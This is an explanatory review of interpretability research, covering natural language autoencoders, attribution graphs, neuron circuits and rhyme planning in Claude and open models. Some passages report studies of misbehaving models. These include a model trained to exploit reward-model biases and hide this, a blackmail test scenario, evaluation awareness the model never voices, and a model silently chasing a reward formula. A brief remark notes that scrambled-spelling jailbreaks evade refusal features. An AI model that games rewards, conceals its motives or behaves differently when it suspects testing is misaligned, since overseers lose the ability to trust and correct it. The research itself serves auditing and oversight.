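Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who mentioned vodka. That word does not seem to explain the reply, because descriptions of the activations at earlier tokens already referred to Russian, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

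Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the descriptions for language names in five conversations, each of which switched into a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote in it, while other foreign languages almost never appeared. The model seemed to persistently represent the user's first language as something other than English.

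The descriptions suggested a cause in the training data. Someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the responses untranslated, which would have taught the model to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched for such data and found it. This is good evidence for the hypothesis because the search could have found nothing, and its result doesn't depend on whether the descriptions were accurate.

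### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

In the blackmail scenario, which Anthropic also used in its lens experiments, Opus 4.6 sometimes declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test. But one description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). A grader model checked each description for signs that the model recognised a test, and a single positive description flagged the whole transcript. The grader agreed with two of the authors on 97% of 186 descriptions. The method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never voiced suspicion. It flagged 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming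 problems, and under 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved when it should:

- **Tests and real use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. In real coding sessions, it flagged 2 of 50, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
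- **Steering.** Adding a direction for being tested to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **Realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like messages from real users. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

These checks show that the descriptions respond to something that differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that this is a belief that the model is being tested. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a representation of artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. A model can recognise a familiar kind of problem without concluding that someone is testing it. The objection seems strongest for SWE-bench,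 where one description that was counted as showing awareness merely described the text as consistent with the benchmark's format.

The percentages also depend heavily on the rule for flagging a transcript. If the 50 descriptions were independent, flagging 0.6% of them would flag 26% of transcripts, since $1 - 0.994^{50} \approx 0.26$. The rule can also miss cases, since on the blackmail evaluation the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

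### An auditing benchmark

The auditing benchmark used a different model, a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Anthropic first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide this.

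An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To win, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known biases of reward models, not just find a few odd habits. Without access to the training data, agents won 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Those tools included sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of learned features. The tools revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not their common motive.

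This is a clear improvement, although the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The results also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. When it read a layer just before the middle of the model, the descriptions mentioned reward models and sometimes named the Oxford study. When it read a layer two thirds of the way up, they mentioned only specific biases. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

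The verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. When it named the study, it may have read the name from the activation, or a hint in the activation may have led it to draw on the knowledge in its own weights. The difference matters if we want to know what that activation contained. It may not matter to an auditor, because either way the information came from the model under investigation.

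### How often the descriptions are false

Claims about the text the model was reading are the easiest to check. For Opus 4.6, a grader found support for 64% of claims about the text's theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about finer details. False claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention.

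*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained three wrong names. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.6, because the models, texts and graders all differed.

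Yet the same descriptions contained a lot of usable information. When Lek and colleagues gave a judge only a description and ten possible continuations of the text, the judge picked the real one at least 96% of the time. A description can get every name wrong and still show that the passage is about a singer's name.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, and give more weight to claims that appear at several token positions. In their tests, claims that recurred over the last ten tokens of a text were more likely to be true, probably for two reasons. First, a theme such as Korean history affects the activations at many positions and makes a larger difference to the reconstruction than the name of a king does, so training favours getting the theme right. Second, an invented detail is less likely to recur by chance. If the verbalizer picked at random from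 ten kings, two descriptions would agree only one time in ten.

Repetition doesn't protect against systematic errors, though. The same verbalizer describes the activation at every position, and neighbouring activations are similar, so it can repeat the same mistake. The tests also covered only claims about the text, so it's unknown whether repetition makes claims about the model's reasoning more reliable.

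More training doesn't necessarily reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding true claims directly. Doing so throughout training left the descriptions vague and hedged, which makes a claim harder to get wrong but less useful. Limiting the reward to a short final phase made claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere, except that the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers added by steering.

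### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Suppose every text were about either dogs or baking. A verbalizer could label every dog text "baking" and every baking text "dogs". The reconstructor would learn to reverse the two, and the loss could be as low as with correct labels, although every description would be false. The summaries at the start of training are supposed to prevent this by giving both models the ordinary meanings of words.

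A July 2026 robustness study on Qwen2.5-7B, which Lek and colleagues cite, tested what happens when the summaries are bad. One autoencoder started from Claude's usual summaries. For the other, Claude wrote deliberately false statements loosely related to each text. For a text about Latin American textile art, it claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning, and a grader scored how many of their claims fitted the source text:

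| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained at the start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims at the start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

With false summaries, 99.3% of the final claims were implausible, but the reconstruction was almost as good. The usual version wasn't reliable either, and its claims became less plausible during training. Its final figure of 7.6% is close to what Lek and colleagues found for the autoencoder Anthropic released for the same model.

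Part of the explanation may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last token correctly, and that token matters a great deal for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on each summary's final paragraph, which concerns the last token, still reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn, as in the example of dogs and baking.

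The same study showed that training does remove some kinds of error. When Claude ended every summary by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence vanished from the descriptions within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. A sentence that never changes uses up space without giving the reconstructor any information, but a false sentence can help if it changes with the activation. The study covered one small, older model and a fairly small set of training texts, so the percentages may not carry over to Claude. But the flaw it exposed is in the loss, which is the same for every model.

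Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the exact wording carries little of the information. This makes a hidden code less likely, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, since "dogs" in the example above would work just as well in French.

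The loss can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues consider an activation that is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. Correctly describing it as "horizontal" rules out half of these. But the remaining two average to zero, as all four did, so the best possible guess has the same expected error as before and the description earns no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise, as "horizontal" does in this example. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims from 78% to 61% while keeping the descriptions about as informative.

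Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the second could be false without affecting the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims generally hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the trend was noisy, and all of the claims were about the text.

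### What independent checks show

Šekrst and Geld argue that descriptions are hardest to check when checking matters most, because researchers have no record of a model's hidden goal to compare them with. This is a serious problem, but some descriptions make predictions that researchers can test without such a record, as the Russian case shows.

In another test, Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions of its activations did mention the reward, so the researchers edited them to say that even numbers were penalised. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. This produced odd answers much more often than adding a random vector did. A similar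 edit changed the planned rhyme of a couplet in about half of attempts.

So the text led to a direction that affects the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld note that it is unclear whether that direction represents a belief about rewards, an instruction or simply a tendency towards certain answers. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

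Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the descriptions contain knowledge that a model can't easily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. Qwen saw either the text or descriptions of its own activations while reading it. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. This is some of the best evidence that a verbalizer can extract something useful, because guesses copied from the text should give Qwen little advantage over the text itself. The text may still have contained the same information, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

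Better reconstruction didn't always make the descriptions more useful for such tasks. All of Bazzani and Mossing's test scores rose over the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for working out a book's date and for identifying how Qwen solved maths problems.

The most demanding test measured whether the descriptions help predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviour from real conversations and measured how it changed when they edited the prompt. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misread what a short piece of code would return. When they renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error only once in 30 attempts. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour,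 with or without tools for reading activations.

Natural language autoencoders, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve on predictions made from the transcript alone. This result held for two models under study and for agents built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it affected. But when an edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

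## How are the steps inside one prediction drawn as a graph?

A list of concepts doesn't show how one concept leads to another. Suppose a lens shows "Texas" and then "Austin" while a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model may have worked out the state and then recalled its capital. Or it may have gone straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", two words that often occur together, and represented Texas without using it. The readout fits both explanations, and a swap can distinguish them only if the researcher already suspects that Texas matters.

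An attribution graph is an attempt to draw all the steps inside one prediction. Its nodes are features active on one prompt, and its arrows show estimates of how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known version, which was developed on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method begins by training a second network to find the features.

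### Features that imitate a layer

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder. This small network turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. The rebuilding is imperfect, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes

$$h = \mathrm{decode}(f) + e$$

where the error term $e$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

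A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not what a layer does with it. A transcoder does something slightly different. It receives the input of a feed-forward part and predicts that part's output, again through a list of mostly inactive features, so it can stand in for the computation. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones:

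$$f_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(E_\ell\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat m_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D_{k \to \ell}\, f_k$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $E_\ell$ and $D_{k \to \ell}$ are learned matrices, and $\hat m_\ell$ is the prediction of the true feed-forward output $m_\ell$. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat m_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ and penalises active features.

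The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

### From a substitute model to a graph

Once the transcoder is trained, researchers can run the model with it in place of every feed-forward part, leaving attention unchanged. On the 18-layer model, this substitute's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a substitute that matches the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular prediction.

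Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record, at every layer and position, the gap between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's output. They add these gaps to the substitute as constants. They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected substitute produces exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that it works in the same way, because the added constants would guarantee the match even if the transcoder were useless.

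With these quantities fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so influence between features is easy to calculate. The arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $f_s$ is the strength of the source. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from the source's output to the target's input, through the residual stream and through attention heads with their weights held fixed. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the likely output tokens and the error terms. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, because nothing in the method explains where the errors come from.

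A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. The software takes the absolute size of each arrow and scales the arrows into every node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of scaled arrows, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Invented numbers for the Dallas prompt illustrate this measure. Suppose the feature "say Austin" gets 50% of its input from "Texas", 30% from "say a capital" and 20% from error terms. "Texas" gets 80% of its input from the word "Dallas", "say a capital" gets 90% from the word "capital", and error terms supply the rest of each. Then $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 67\%$ of the influence on "say Austin" traces back to words in the prompt, and the other 33% comes from error terms.

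By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves about one node in ten and about one arrow in 500. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so people simplify the graph further by hand. They read the texts on which each feature is active, label the feature, and merge features that play a similar role into a group called a supernode. For example, one prompt activated three features for the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged them because the model was completing an acronym and only the word's first letter, D, mattered.

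### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Dallas prompt is the introductory example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". After grouping, the main routes in the graph are:

- "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin"
- "capital" → "say a capital" → "say Austin"

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes two steps, from the city to the state and then from the state to its capital. They also found evidence of a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the model apparently uses both reasoning and recall.

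The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it on the real model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

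They then built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a "California" group where the "Texas" group had been. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Some of these experiments are more informative than others. An arrow's weight already gives how much a change in the source should change the target, and in many of the tests, the researchers hold attention fixed and clamp the feed-forward outputs up to a chosen layer. Direct effects within that range have to agree with the graph, because the experiment repeats the graph's arithmetic. Effects further along are more informative, especially those on the model's final output. The strongest evidence in the example is therefore "Sacramento", a specific new answer that no arrow guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues also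 fixed their labels and groups before running the interventions, which makes it harder to adjust the interpretation to fit the results.

Some choices made the interventions more likely to succeed. In the companion paper, Ameisen and colleagues say that they typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push a feature well below zero to change the output, because setting it to zero was not enough. They suspect this is because their features capture the mechanisms incompletely. In the capital-city example, swapping in places that weren't US states sometimes also took a stronger push.

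### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, including a well-known one about a planned rhyme, come from that quarter. They say even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error terms are part of the trouble. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's words, which was 67% in the invented example. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues give a representative score of 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with ordinary transcoders, each confined to one layer. So even with the better tool, about two fifths of the influence started in error terms, which nobody can interpret. A more lenient measure, which covers only the immediate inputs of the important nodes, was 80% for the cross-layer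 transcoder and 78% for the ordinary ones.

Error nodes are a bigger problem when the text is unusual. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The graph showed features related to refusal but not what had triggered them. This is a problem for safety work, because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text.

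The transcoder can also reproduce a layer's output by a different route from the original model's. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph made with one-layer transcoders contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features strengthening one another. The cross-layer graph had a single set of Copenhagen features in layer 1. It was much easier to read, but it left out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model contains that loop, the cross-layer graph is less accurate than the one-layer graph.

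To measure this kind of error, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the corrected substitute and the original in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the disagreement grew considerably over further layers. A different test gave better results. When they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. A researcher can therefore put some trust in the graphs to show which features influence which others, but less in the details of a long chain.

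A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. If the model makes something up about a person it half recognises, we need to find out why those features stayed off, but the graph won't include them unless someone adds them.

### What pruning and grouping add

The amount of pruning is a choice, and Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They show its effect on a prompt where the model completes the acronym of an invented security group:

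| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Inputs to important nodes accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 87% |
| 90% | 137 | 83% |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 70% |
| 70% | 27 | 58% |

A graph with 27 nodes is much easier to read than one with 236, but it accounts for much less of the input to the important nodes.

Grouping features depends even more on judgement. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, the "Michael Jordan" group included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. The researchers included it because it was active on the name and had a relevant effect, which seems reasonable, but the finished diagram shows only a box labelled "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method that worked in every case. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explain, because they had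 deliberately left out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

The researchers group features partly because some are too narrow on their own. They found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of them. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features. Labels can also be wrong. The researchers mislabelled some features even for two-digit addition, where they could later check each feature against every possible sum.

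Anthropic released its tools for open models in May 2025, and its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Interpreting them takes time. The work described in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* began with several days of annotating activations by hand. The post proposes running related prompts with different wording and labelling each feature by which prompts activate it. That would make labels more consistent, though someone still has to choose the prompts.

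### Explaining where attention goes

Fixing the attention weights makes the calculation possible, but it also removes a large part of the explanation. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original kind of graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there.

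In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to answer it. Before the softmax, a head's score between positions $t$ and $j$ depends on the product of a query and a key. Leaving out a constant factor and any adjustment for position, we can write it as

$$s_{tj} = h_t^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, h_j$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If each residual-stream vector is a sum of feature directions $\phi_i$ with strengths $f_i$, plus a bias and an error, multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

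$$s_{tj} = \sum_{i,\,k} f_i^{(t)} f_k^{(j)}\, \big(\phi_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \phi_k\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

A researcher can sort these terms by size to see which pairs of features, one from each position, raised the score.

Readers also need to know which attention heads carried the influence shown by each arrow. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. With 40 heads per layer, plus the option of skipping attention, three layers allow $41^3 = 68{,}921$ routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer and they can list every head's share of it. But they gave up the transcoders' linear treatment of the feed-forward parts, and the influences they calculate there may hold only for the particular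 prompt.

In the Sally example, the important heads attended more to name tokens, especially names of aunts or uncles. Other heads had earlier moved information from "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as an aunt's name. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features where the important heads read them, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to do this in 3–10% of the heads, apparently because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

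Asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku says "Yes", and asked whether it is red, it says "No". Kamath and colleagues found that the two cases differed in which attention heads carried information from "banana". One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. In both cases, the arrows started from fairly similar features at "banana" but led to different destinations. Steering both sets' input from "yellow" towards "red" flipped the answer to "No". The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. A graph with fixed attention would have shown the arrows but not how the heads distinguish the two cases.

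The extension explains scores, but a head's attention weights also depend on the scores at all other positions. The researchers have to look through those positions manually to find the important competitors. Error terms also remain a problem. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, heads attended to the option "1945" because it carried "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct. In 2026, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* still described the field as lacking tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

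### Drawing the model's own neurons

Transcoders need a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours for a larger transcoder on the 9-billion-parameter version. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) raises the more basic concern that circuits made from learned features may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's true mechanisms. Sparse autoencoders can even find plausible-looking features in untrained networks.

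That paper's alternative is to train new models with few connections and prune them to the parts needed for a simple task. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents four lines of evidence that the pruning produces unfaithful circuits. Its warning applies to any search for the smallest circuit that still does the task, because the full model may use a different one.

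A simpler option is to draw the neurons the model already has. Researchers had mostly avoided this because so many neurons are polysemantic, and Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoders on all their measures. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the output of the feed-forward part, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. They used the neurons' own values before that matrix, and the resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller.

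Their main test used sentences such as "The parents", after which Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". Let $m$ be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. To evaluate a circuit $C$, they replaced every neuron outside it with its average value and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the neurons averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. With an improved way of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons came close to 1, and averaging just those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. For comparison, the much smaller Gemma 2 2B has 239,616 neurons. Sparse autoencoder features offered no clear advantage in circuit size.

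Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons in a Llama model. They found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and steering these sets changed the answer. This makes the two-step account more believable, because the evidence no longer comes from just one model and one company's transcoder. Like the original graphs, though, the neuron method treats attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't show how the model computes them. Choosing between "is" and "are" in sentences built from a template is also a very simple language task.

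### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* brought the argument to a wider audience in October 2026. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. According to the essay, a neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts has usually started with one concept and then expanded to related ones. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is typical, researchers can study neurons directly, without a second model to separate the concepts.

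The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (Neurons in current models can have positive or negative activations, and each sign counts as a pole.) In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools, newer models and differences in definition may each explain some of the change. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one treats as a single thing. People can usually find a way to connect two concepts after the fact, so a count of "related" jobs needs a stricter test than whether a person finds the link plausible.

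Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

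The objection that the essay was a hunch became weaker in November, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, which a judge model used to distinguish texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also helped to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is more impressive because random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

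The result about weak activations looks less favourable across models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The 92.2% figure also left out a block that processes every token. When that block is counted, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%.

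The 286,000 neurons and the 200 that Arora and colleagues needed are compatible because the tasks differ. Choosing between two forms of a verb requires only what differs between them, whereas keeping a model's predictions intact on ordinary text requires everything it might use for any token. So a graph built from neurons can be small and accurate for a narrow choice even if the model as a whole is far from readable, which is roughly Hilton's point. We can't tell from these counts whether 90% of neurons have one main job, but inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test that.

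## How is activity followed across many generated tokens?

The methods described so far mostly examine one forward pass, or one position within it. A model's answer can run to thousands of tokens, and each forward pass depends on the earlier ones through the generated tokens and the stored keys and values. An activation that seems to do nothing when it first appears may therefore affect the output hundreds of tokens later.

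If the most likely token has a probability of 95% at every step, the chance that 100 draws in a row all pick it is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Two runs of that length from the same prompt will therefore almost always diverge. From then on their activations belong to different texts, so a full recording of one run doesn't show how the others would have gone.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-studied case, writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, spans only a few words. The line has to make sense and end on a rhyme. A model could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose the rhyme in advance and write towards it. Anthropic has used three methods to study which Claude does.

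In the 2025 attribution-graph study, Claude 3.5 Haiku received the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected to find improvisation. Features for the sound of "it" fed features for candidate words at that position, including "rabbit" and "habit", and these fed the prediction of "rabbit".

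That graph explains only the last word. To find out whether the plan also shaped the rest of the line, the researchers made a second graph, for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features appeared in it and promoted features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit", with different words in the middle as well as at the end, as *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder missed some features.

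In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the example on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a description and back. The description of the line break mentioned a rabbit many times, along with invented material such as a remark about painting in a white jacket. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and converted both versions back into activations. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two, they changed the activation at the line break to

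$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" no longer appeared at the end of the line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This method lets a researcher edit a plan as ordinary text, without first finding the right features. The result is weaker evidence of planning a rhyme, though, because the edit overrode the rhyme (neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it"), and changing carrots to cheese could have made a mouse more likely anyway. The added vector was also at least half as long as the activation. As a more precise test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus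 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder trained on the layer where the 2025 study had found the plan.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, used a lens swap to change a planned rhyme. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night," and the readout at the start of the second line contained "fight". The model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers used the swap to replace "fight" with "light", which also rhymes with "night", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned word therefore affected "morning", which the model wrote before "light". The swap acted at every token position, so it doesn't show where the model kept the plan. The 2025 study had tested positions separately, and its intervention worked only at the line break.

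None of the three methods shows why the model picks one of several possible rhymes. The interventions are also weak evidence of how often Claude plans on its own, since a model may respond to an inserted plan even if it rarely makes one itself.

### Rhymes in open models

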